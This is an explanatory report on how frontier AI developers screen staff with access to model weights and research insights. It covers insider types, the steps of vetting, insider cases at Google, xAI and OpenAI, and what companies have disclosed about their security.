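# Personnel screening at frontier AI developers: what companies disclose, what is recommended and what the law allows

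## What is personnel screening, and why would an AI developer need it?

Personnel screening, or vetting, means checking a person's identity, history and ties before giving them access to something sensitive, and sometimes again while they have that access. Governments vet officials who will read classified papers, and banks vet staff who will handle customers' money. Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have reason to screen people because the weights of their models and the know-how for making new ones are worth stealing.

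### What there is to steal

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they are stored in files. Training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, gives figures for the models of the time. Training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief who copied the files could run the model with enough computing power and knowledge of its architecture (its structure before training), which RAND thought a thief might work out from the weights. The developer could not control how anyone used the copy.

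Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how behind a model. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes new architectures, ways of cleaning training data, methods for improving a model after its main training run and tricks that make it cheaper to run. It excludes general knowledge that is already public. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are found in code, documents, chat threads and people's heads, and some are very small. Participants in the RAND workshop pointed out that an idea as consequential as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could escape through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

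Someone who steals a model's weights gets a working model. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains from then on, but to benefit from it, the thief needs the chips, data and engineers to use it, or a buyer who has them. Few people have the most valuable insights. Brookings' *Researchers united* reports one technologist's estimate that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number has since grown, but people who can advance the state of the art remain scarce.

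### Why authorised access counts for so much

An outside attacker has to find a way in, avoid notice and locate the right files, all of which an employee may do on an ordinary working day. RAND's classification of attackers gives a rough sense of the difference. It puts a lone insider in the same class as an outside team of about ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to $1 million on one operation, because defending against either takes a comparable investment. The insider has far less money and skill than the team but makes up for it with access. The insider's advantage is even larger for insights because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe, a knowledgeable employee can take an insight out of the company alone.

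Screening matters most for employees with privileged access, which lets a person copy or change model weights or alter the systems that protect them. Most employees don't have it. RAND's closest term is "sensitive interactions", which covers direct access to the weights, code that can access them, and any code or configuration file that affects the system's security. Under that definition, an engineer who maintains the company's login system may have privileged access without opening a weights file.

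Experts disagree about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some of those RAND interviewed insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The number matters for screening because a company can investigate thirty people more thoroughly than three thousand.

### Kinds of insider

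The word "insider" has a broad and a narrow sense. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources, including vendors and repair people. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security and AI, uses the word only for people who betray trust. The broad sense suits screening better because a company has to check everyone who holds access, and nearly all of them will turn out to be harmless.

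A malicious insider acts on their own account. CISA mentions people who want to "get even" over a missed promotion or bonus, and others who take intellectual property in the mistaken hope that it will advance their careers. Theft is only part of it. An insider can also sabotage, for instance by deleting code, or at an AI company by tampering with a model in training. (The two RAND studies confine themselves mostly to theft, so sabotage gets less attention than it probably deserves.)

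Outsiders recruit or coerce some employees who joined in good faith. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list bribery, extortion and seduction among the methods. In extortion, the handler often talks the target into a breach that seems minor, then reveals that it was serious and threatens exposure. Martin and Mercer rate insiders directed by a capable outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service or a crime group, as able to do the most harm.

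Careless insiders do not intend harm. CISA distinguishes negligence, where someone knows a rule and ignores it (by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door, for example), from accidents, such as sending an email to the wrong address. AI researchers can also reveal secrets unintentionally, because their field has a habit of open technical discussion and they do not always know which details their employer regards as secret. A skilled questioner at a conference dinner can draw a lot of this information out of them.

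Finally, an infiltrator takes the job already intending to do harm. Some use a false identity. Others apply under their own names after a foreign intelligence service has spent years helping them become strong candidates. This second group is much harder for an employer to detect, because their passports and degrees are real and their referees are telling the truth as they know it.

Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned after they joined, and that deliberate infiltration is less common though "by no means unknown". The true share of infiltrators is presumably higher than the share among known cases, because successful infiltrators are the least likely to be counted. Even so, in most recorded cases the employer could have checked the new hire thoroughly and found nothing, because the person had not yet turned.

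### The steps of screening, from lightest to deepest

*Resources for Onboarding and Employment Screening* (2024), a CISA fact sheet, covers the ordinary checks. It advises employers to match the checks to the risk of each role and to screen contractors and vendors too. The more in-depth screening steps come largely from government practice.

**Identity and right to work.** The employer inspects a passport, driving licence or birth certificate and compares it with past addresses. In the United States it may also use E-Verify, a federal system that compares a new hire's details with government records. These checks catch made-up identities and poor forgeries. An applicant using a real person's stolen details can pass, particularly when nobody at the company meets the applicant face to face.

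**Criminal and employment records.** Screeners search court dockets and police records for convictions, and call former employers and universities to find false claims on a CV. In the United States these records are scattered across many jurisdictions, so a search can miss some of them, and a person who steals for the first time may have no criminal record to find. According to *Building a Comprehensive Insider Threat Defense Program* (2026), criminal-history and reference checks were the main safeguard at many organisations for decades, but are no longer sufficient by themselves.

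**Sanctions and other lists.** The employer compares the candidate's name, and sometimes past employers and universities, with government lists of restricted people and organisations. A match can expose a tie to a listed person or organisation that the candidate didn't disclose. Common names produce false matches, and different spellings hide true ones. The lists also don't include agents whom no government has identified.

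**Finances.** A credit report shows debts, missed payments and bankruptcies, which may make a bribe more tempting. It will not show a private loan or a secret account abroad. Most people in debt never steal anything, so a poor credit report is a reason to ask questions but very weak evidence of wrongdoing.

Questions about foreign ties, such as relatives, property, research funding and past government service abroad, can show where a foreign state might apply pressure. The employer relies heavily on what the candidate chooses to disclose. Although a foreign tie is a vulnerability, it is not a sign of disloyalty, and many honest researchers have one because the field recruits from all over the world.

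**Interviews.** An interviewer can ask about gaps and contradictions that a database search leaves unexplained, and former supervisors may describe conduct that never reached a court. Referees chosen by the candidate tend to speak favourably, so deeper investigations seek out people the candidate did not name. A candidate who lies skilfully and consistently can still pass.

A **polygraph** records breathing, sweating, pulse and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers deception from signs of physiological arousal, so honest people can fail because they are nervous, and a liar who stays calm can pass. Some people do, however, make admissions under the pressure of the test.

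**Continuous vetting** means running automated checks of records for as long as a person holds access. These checks can detect a new arrest or bankruptcy soon after it happens, whereas a one-off check would miss anything that happened later. They can't detect events that leave no record, such as a quiet approach by a foreign recruiter.

These steps verify facts about a person's past more reliably than they predict future behavior. A company can establish whether someone worked where they said they did, but it is harder to tell whether that person will betray the company in three years. Martin and Mercer concede that practitioners still struggle to find valid predictors of insider risk and that many established practices have only limited evidence behind them.

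### Screening, access control and monitoring

Screening determines who gets access, access control determines what that access allows, and monitoring tracks what people do with it. Discussions of AI security often treat these three measures as one, although each fails in a different way.

Screening by itself leaves a company with people it has reason to trust and nothing to limit the damage if it is wrong about one of them. Access control supplies some limits. RAND recommends software interfaces that let staff work with a model without being able to copy its weights, approval by more than one person for sensitive actions and, at higher levels of protection, hardware that caps how fast data can leave the servers. Because weights are so large, a cap can matter a great deal: at one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file takes more than eleven days to get out. (RAND's experts argued about this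 measure, some calling it extremely useful and others ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.)

But the people who administer the controls can often get round them. Employees also accumulate permissions as they change roles, because nobody cancels the old ones. Martin and Mercer cite Edward Snowden, who exploited and then expanded his access to IT systems to take huge quantities of classified US files. Revoking a researcher's permissions also doesn't remove the ideas they have already understood.

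Monitoring relies on logs and on software that learns each user's habits and flags departures from them. It can detect changes that happen long after hiring. It is less effective with people who routinely handle sensitive files, because theft may look much like their normal work. An alert may also arrive after the files have been taken, and logs don't capture secrets shared in an in-person conversation.

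A company's insider-risk programme, its standing effort to notice, investigate and prevent misuse of access by its own people, has to coordinate all of this. RAND's work on securing model weights points out that extra spending against one kind of attack does not compensate for a gap in the defence against another. CISA revised its guide to building an insider-risk programme in September 2026, adding material on access control, remote work and involuntary departures, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026).

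### Three employees at one company

Suppose a frontier developer employs a recruiter, a researcher who works with an unreleased model, and an engineer who can copy its weights.

The recruiter has no access to the weights or the research code, so checks on identity, right to work and past employment, with a criminal-record check where the law allows, are probably enough. However, a recruiter who can waive checks could let a planted candidate through. Removing that power, which is a form of access control, would reduce the risk more than investigating the recruiter more deeply.

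The researcher uses the model through an interface that does not release the weights, but knows a good deal about how the company made it. The company might add list checks, careful confirmation of degrees and publications, and an interview about outside funding and second jobs. It would also want to limit how many projects the researcher can see. These measures do little about what the researcher remembers after leaving for a competitor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees may not recognise that what they know is proprietary.

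The case for thorough screening is strongest for the engineer, who has privileged access. Within the law, this screening would cover finances and foreign ties, include interviews with referees beyond those the engineer named, and be repeated for as long as the access lasts. US law mostly prevents private employers from using polygraphs. The company should also require a second person to approve any copying, so that bribing the engineer alone would not be enough to obtain a copy.

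Job titles are a poor guide to how much screening someone needs. A researcher who gets permission to copy the weights for a two-week experiment needs the same checks as an engineer who has that access, and needs them before the experiment begins.

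## What have insiders done at AI companies, and could screening have stopped them?

Few insider cases at AI companies are public. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, over a recorder hidden in a conference room, and he has not yet stood trial. xAI has sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, over files it says he took. US prosecutors have also brought many cases about North Koreans who took remote jobs under false identities, mostly at companies outside AI. A check at hiring would probably have found nothing against Ding or Li. It might have led OpenAI to ask Alfozan a useful question, and it was the best chance of stopping the North Koreans.

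### Linwei Ding at Google

Prosecutors said Ding joined Google in May 2019 and began stealing three years later (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Evidence at his trial showed that between about May 2022 and April 2023 he moved more than two thousand pages of confidential documents from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). The pages described technology for building the machines that train models: the chips Google designs for AI, its systems of graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges did not concern any model's weights.

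His method was simple. Prosecutors told the jury that he copied the documents into the Apple Notes app and turned the notes into PDFs, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports. According to the original indictment of March 2024, this helped him avoid immediate detection. (A tool that watches for known confidential files may not recognise the same text in a new file.)

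The earliest outside tie that prosecutors described dates from around June 2022, about three years after Google hired him and a few weeks after the uploads began. He was then discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, which Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) names as Rongshu. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China, Zhisuan, and acting as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He was still a Google employee when he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai late that year.

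According to the indictment, Google caught Ding in two stages. In early December 2023 it detected that Ding, who was in China, had uploaded more files to a second personal account. He told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his work, signed a statement that he had deleted the files, and did not mention the earlier uploads. Later that month he resigned. Google then learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It was only then that Google cut off his access, locked his laptop and searched his past network activity, finding the uploads going back to May 2022. It also found that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at a US office, which made it look as if he was at work there while he was in China.

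In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that he intended or knew that the thefts would benefit a foreign government, as the offence requires. Chhabria found no sign in the trial evidence that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government affiliations, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to twelve months in prison less a day, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500. Ding is appealing, and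 the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Prosecutors have proved, subject to the appeal, that Ding stole trade secrets while building a competing business. Nobody has proved that he worked for the Chinese state, although accounts written between the verdict and the August ruling often treat him as a spy.

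A background check in 2019 could not have found dealings that began in 2022. A repeat check in 2023 would have had more to find, because by then Ding was running a company, Zhisuan, and looking for investors. Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded a group that helps companies counter economic espionage, told senators that Ding pitched the stolen designs openly in China (Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*). But the usual automated checks would probably have missed Zhisuan. To find it, Google would have had to search Chinese company records and investor events, or ask Ding about outside work and check his answer.

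Access limits and monitoring could have worked earlier, in May 2022, if Google had blocked uploads to personal accounts or investigated the first ones. That may have been difficult because Ding's private account was on Google Cloud, and a connection there from Google's own network presumably doesn't look unusual.

### Xuechen Li at xAI

xAI sued Li in federal court in California in August 2025. According to its complaint, Li joined the company in early 2024 and worked on Grok, its chatbot. In July 2025, after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI stock, he copied confidential files to a personal system, and three days later he resigned. xAI says it found the copying in its security logs in August, and that Li admitted in a meeting to taking files and covering his tracks.

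These are one side's claims in a civil case. In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Courts make such orders to limit possible harm while a case goes on, so the order is not a finding that he stole anything.

If xAI's account is right, most forms of vetting are poorly suited to a case like this. The complaint describes a move between two American companies, with no foreign sponsor and no false CV. Li could have passed a thorough investigation in 2024, and another in June 2025. Selling shares and interviewing with a competitor are legal and extremely common in the industry, so treating them as warning signs would put a large part of the workforce under suspicion. Cutting off access when an employee gives notice is a sensible rule, but it would have come three days late. A technical block on copying sensitive files to a personal device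 might have worked, or an alert that someone read the same day.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier and encrypted its contents. FBI agents arrested Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, on 9 October. The US Department of Justice made the case public four days later in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

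He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications. The charge carries up to five years in prison, and he is presumed innocent. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) notes that the complaint does not allege spying. In a court filing, prosecutors suggested that he wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both.

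What prosecutors allege goes well beyond the charge. They say that before 28 September Alfozan used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat. They also say that in the same week someone using his wife's chatbot account asked how to build a continuous audio recorder and encrypt its memory card. On 5 October, after OpenAI had found the device, he allegedly entered the room and appeared to look behind the television, and security staff found a second, similar recorder in his bag the same day. These details come from Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*. (Some later reports date the planting itself to 5 October, which doesn't fit the complaint.)

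Investigators then found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens from OpenAI meetings throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). If so, the recording began weeks before anyone installed the device that OpenAI found. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) adds that prosecutors found AI-generated transcripts, which he had sorted by date and content.

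The evidence of a foreign connection is weaker than the early headlines implied. Prosecutors say that Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was recruiting him for an AI project in the kingdom (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026)). But a job offer does not mean he was asked to spy. When Magistrate Judge Alex Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond on 24 November, he said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors say they are still investigating, and the day after his release they asked the court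 to return him to jail because he might flee. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

OpenAI hired Alfozan in July 2025. According to Kanchwala's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, his LinkedIn profile lists degrees from MIT and Berkeley and a job at Meta. If those are genuine, an ordinary check would have confirmed them and looked no further. If the WhatsApp contact did run through all of 2025, some of it came before he was hired. He was also a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm, though it is unclear since when. An interviewer who asked directly about outside business roles and contact with foreign officials might have learned of both, if he answered honestly. Such an answer would have justified a further conversation and perhaps some limits on his work, but it would not have been evidence that he planned to record anyone.

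Prosecutors say that by May 2026 the royal was telling him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and that he agreed. A later check would again have depended on what he chose to disclose. The alleged conduct inside OpenAI left more evidence. He apparently got into a room he had no authority to enter, so a door that opened only for approved badges might have prevented the whole episode.

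### Warnings about access at OpenAI

Some former OpenAI employees were not surprised. Reuters reported in November 2026 that staff had been raising security concerns with the company's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). The main complaint, from five unnamed sources, was about how much each employee could see. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat service.

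OpenAI disputes part of this. It says that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, that the shared repository does not contain model weights, and that its recent actions show its security programme working. Reuters' sources also say that in August an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

Anonymous former staff may have grievances, and outsiders can't check what they say about internal systems. Still, both accounts describe a large shared repository. They disagree about how much important material it holds, and a hiring mistake can do more damage if it holds more.

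In one example from the same court filings, Alfozan allegedly used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A tool that finds such documents for any employee is also a form of access, and a company could easily forget to limit it.

### North Korean workers under false names

Since at least 2022, the US government has been warning companies about North Koreans who take remote technology jobs under stolen or borrowed identities and send their wages home to fund the regime. Typically, a helper in the United States receives the company laptop and keeps it running at home while the worker controls it from abroad. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who ran such a "laptop farm", pleaded guilty and was sentenced in July 2025 to eight and a half years in prison. Her scheme placed workers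 at more than 300 US companies.

Most of these workers seem to want a salary, but some take data. In a June 2025 indictment, prosecutors alleged that one worker accessed files controlled under US arms-export rules at a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. Frontier developers also recruit remotely, and Anthropic mentions applicants with false identities in its filing to go public.

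A check at hiring matters most when applicants lie about their identity, because the fraud exists on the first day, but it can still fail. In July 2024 KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff in security, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean software engineer after four video interviews and a clean background check. The check came back clean because the applicant had stolen a real American's identity. KnowBe4 noticed only when the engineer's new laptop began to load malware, and disconnected it within the hour.

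The company had to confirm that the person on the screen was the person in the records to catch the fraud. The most reliable way was to meet the new hire, compare their face with their passport, and hand over the laptop in person. This is cheaper than a counterintelligence investigation and would probably defeat most of these schemes.

### What each check could have shown

| Case | Status, early December 2026 | Check at hiring | Later check | Access limit or monitoring |
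|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Theft convictions stand, appeal pending; espionage convictions overturned | Nothing in 2019 | Second job in China, from mid-2022 | Uploads to a personal account, from May 2022 |
| Li, xAI | Alleged in a civil suit | Probably nothing in 2024 | Probably nothing | Copying to a personal system, July 2025 |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Charged, awaiting trial | Perhaps Saudi contacts in 2025, if he disclosed them | The same, and a job approach by May 2026 | Questions about executives and entry to the room, September 2026 |
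| North Korean workers | Some guilty pleas; other charges unproved | False identity, if someone matches the face to the document | Mismatched identity or location | Remote control or malware on the laptop, sometimes on day one |

The last column looks the most promising partly because we already know how these cases ended. Many honest employees also save files to the wrong account or look up where an executive sits, and a security team can't tell at the time which of these events will end in court. The checks in the earlier columns are limited because they often depend on what employees say about themselves. Lyons notes that US law does not require anyone to disclose membership of a foreign talent programme, so a company may have no way to know that a new employee draws a second salary from one linked to China's military.

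### The missing cases

A handful of cases is too few to show how often insiders steal from AI companies, or what share of them screening would stop. Lyons told the senators that most economic espionage goes unreported. A company that reports a theft has to pay for a long investigation, may face retaliation in the Chinese market and may see its share price fall. US accounting rules require it to disclose a loss only if the loss is probable and can be estimated, and the future value of a stolen design can rarely be estimated. By his account, the Justice Department brings ten to twenty cases a year, compared with thousands of incidents. Lyons gives no source for the thousands, and his group has a stake in the answer because it helps companies defend themselves. The figure is a rough guess, though his claim that most thefts go unreported is easier to believe.

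The cases that reach court are also unrepresentative. The FBI calls protecting American AI one of its highest counterintelligence priorities, so a theft with a foreign connection is more likely to lead to charges than one that benefits a domestic competitor. Sabotage hardly appears at all. In the best-known example, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with the training of a model.

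Court cases also leave out screening's successes, because they involve only people who were hired. If a recruiter rejects an applicant over an odd gap in a CV, or a would-be thief doesn't apply because the company is known to be thorough, there is no court case. The omission makes checks at hiring look less useful than they may be.

The people who get caught are probably the less careful ones. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the August ruling, which said the evidence showed that Ding's theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Google has one of the best security teams in the industry, but it still took about nineteen months to find the first uploads.

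## What have frontier AI companies disclosed about vetting their staff?

Frontier developers have published a fair amount about who can access their model weights but very little about how they vet those people. Anthropic has told a newspaper that it vets personnel strictly, but the claim came without a description of the checks. In the safety frameworks published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, the passages on protecting weights deal mostly with permissions, encryption and monitoring. These disclosures show roughly how an Anthropic engineer gets permission to open a weights file, but not whether anyone first asked about the engineer's debts, second jobs or ties abroad.

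### Anthropic

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, according to *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026). The newspaper published the claim in November 2026, in an article on foreign espionage against large technology companies. The article also reported that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff, citing a person familiar with the company's plans.

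A company could honestly call its vetting "strict" if it searched criminal records and telephoned two former employers, or if it spent three months interviewing people the candidate never named. The statement also doesn't specify whether the vetting applies to everyone or only to people with privileged access. It is still useful, because a journalist, a regulator or a former employee can now hold the company to it.

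Anthropic was a little more specific in the documents for its stock-market listing, which it filed on 26 October 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Files for Potentially the Biggest IPO Ever* (2026). It wrote that it had been, and expected to continue to be, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". According to Constantin, it also warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

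Lawyers write warnings like these partly to protect the company, since investors who lose money to a danger it left out may sue. The warning about pressure is therefore weak evidence that anyone has pressured Anthropic's staff. The sentence about false identities is stronger evidence because it describes something that has already happened. Anthropic must have identified at least some of these applicants, through its own checks or a tip. Knowing how many there were, and whether any received a company laptop and login, would be much more informative.

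In the same filing, Anthropic told investors that it had put off the main training run of a new model for more than a month while it strengthened safeguards against theft of model weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). That is a long delay in this industry, and it is evidence that the company takes theft seriously. But the safeguards may have been entirely technical, so the delay isn't evidence of how Anthropic vets its staff.

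*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is the most detailed account of Anthropic's security. It describes the measures the company adopted for the release of its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Two-party control is the measure that bears most directly on insiders. An employee who needs access to the model's weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. In a July 2023 post, Anthropic had recommended much the same arrangement to the whole industry, with nobody having standing access to critical systems and staff asking a coworker for access for a limited period.

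The measures Anthropic described in its report do not include background checks on staff, but the report covers only a selection from more than a hundred new controls. The closest it comes is a rule about permissions from the company's earlier, lower security standard: "An insider risk program should tie access to job roles."

Anthropic was unusually frank about which insiders the 2025 standard did not cover. It defined a "basic" insider as someone with no access, standing or temporary, to systems that process model weights. A "sophisticated" insider was someone who had such access or could request it. The company promised strong controls against basic insiders and declared sophisticated ones out of scope, together with any insider working for a foreign state. So the standard covered a recruiter who went looking for the weights but not an engineer whose job included handling them. (Two-party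 control applied to the engineer all the same. Anthropic simply did not promise that it would be enough.)

The company said its standard excluded states that target it specifically, including through its own employees, because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not add much to the harm such states could already do. This argument is reasonable for states but weaker for an engineer who steals for money. The engineer could sell the weights to a criminal group, and the standard was meant to stop criminal groups.

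Anthropic's security must now protect against insider threats, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the third version of the company's main safety policy. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry defend against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and refers to the fourth of RAND's five security levels. The people who run a company's checks normally answer to the chief executive, so somebody else, such as the board or an outside firm, would have to vet the chief executive and have the power to act on the result.

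#### Contractors and outside audits

Many people who work on Anthropic's models are not its employees. Anthropic requires partners that run the models on their own systems to have equivalent security, including "insider threat protections", which could mean background checks, monitoring or both.

Data-labelling vendors supply workers who write and grade examples for training. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few of these contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key for sending requests to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable at the time. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and nobody took any model weights, but the route had been open for several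 weeks. The vendors presumably hired these workers, so even very strict vetting of Anthropic's own employees might not have covered them.

Anthropic likely runs some background checks, and an outside auditor has likely looked at how, though the evidence is indirect. The company is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The standard's controls include background checks on job candidates, and a company must justify leaving any control out. But employers decide how thorough the checks are, and an auditor could pass a routine criminal-record search.

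Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, provides for regular risk reports, with sections on what the company may redact and on external review. A reviewer who could read the redacted parts would be well placed to examine staff vetting, if Anthropic included it in the review.

### OpenAI

Most public information about staff security at OpenAI concerns its buildings and the people it has hired to protect them. The Financial Times reported that the company had recruited from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different entry rules. Constantin adds that Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became head of corporate security in August 2025, and that the board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency.

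In a brief statement to the paper, OpenAI said that it takes protecting its technology, data and people "seriously and as a matter of national importance". The quoted words did not mention vetting, so the public knows less about how OpenAI checks its staff than about how it controls entry to its buildings.

The new hires probably help, because someone who has investigated espionage will recognise a recruitment attempt more readily than an ordinary human-resources manager and will ask better interview questions. But former officials lose their legal powers when they join a company. They can't search classified files for a candidate's name or compel a bank to hand over records, so a security team full of former intelligence officers could still be working from the same court records and credit reports as any other employer.

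The physical barriers address a different problem, employees entering rooms like the one where staff had found a hidden recorder less than two months before the article came out.

OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets out security practices for models that reach what OpenAI calls "High" capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, collects passages from this and similar policies. OpenAI groups its practices under six headings: threat modelling and risk management, defence in depth, access management, secure development and supply chain, operational security, and auditing and transparency. None of the headings is specifically about personnel, though a rule on background checks could fit under several of them.

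### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

By December 2025 twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, and METR found that eleven of them addressed the security of model weights. Some of these companies have since revised their policies, and METR quotes only selected passages, so a company may vet its staff even if the quoted passages don't mention it. The passages do show what each company chose to emphasise.

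**Google DeepMind** set goals using RAND's security levels. It recommended level 2 for a model that gives meaningful help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and level 3 for one that has substantially sped up AI development. It recommended level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams, but said the whole field would have to adopt it. RAND's levels don't require protection against insiders until level 3. This version of the policy therefore did not commit Google to security meant to stop a malicious employee for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, though Google may well do better in practice. Google also treated the levels as goals and expected the specific measures to change, so even level 3 did not commit it to any particular background check.

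**Meta** said it would restrict access to a model that reaches its "critical" risk threshold to "a small number of experts", and access to one that reaches its "high" threshold to a core research team. It has apparently limited access to its offices in a similar way. According to the Financial Times article that Constantin summarises, its Superintelligence Lab is in a Menlo Park building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Requiring vice-presidents to get approval is a good sign, because seniority is often used to justify unnecessary access. But Meta describes choosing people for their expertise, which is what would make a dishonest employee dangerous.

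**Microsoft** explicitly mentioned insiders, promising that models posing a high risk would have security that protects against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", a phrase that closely resembles RAND's description of level 3. It would restrict access to the weights of its most capable models to core research, safety and security teams, encrypt the weights, and have red teams (testers who act as attackers) try to steal them. For critical-risk models, it expected to need tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging. These are all technical measures, which would hinder a dishonest researcher but would not help Microsoft identify one.

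**Amazon** gave the most practical detail about permissions. Its engineers and data scientists must belong to the right "Critical Permission Groups" and log in from a company-managed computer with a hardware token. This ties vetting to privileged access only if joining a group triggers a deeper check. If a manager can add someone with one click, the group is only an access list. The passages in METR don't show which is closer to the truth.

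**xAI** made the boldest claim, stating that its security was sufficient to prevent "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information. An employee acting for himself is a non-state actor, and xAI says in its suit against Xuechen Li that it noticed his alleged copying only after he had resigned. Both statements could be true if the files fell outside what xAI calls critical, or if it tightened security afterwards. Otherwise the claim is hard to believe.

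Companies of this size very likely run some background checks. Microsoft and Amazon supply cloud services for classified US government work, so both employ people with security clearances and know what a thorough investigation involves. Neither company makes clear in these policies whether it applies any of that experience to vetting the people who handle model weights.

### What two senators asked

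On 29 April 2026 Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, wrote about Chinese espionage to nine AI companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. The senators asked nine questions and requested written answers by 26 May. The Office of Senator Jim Banks published the full text in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026).

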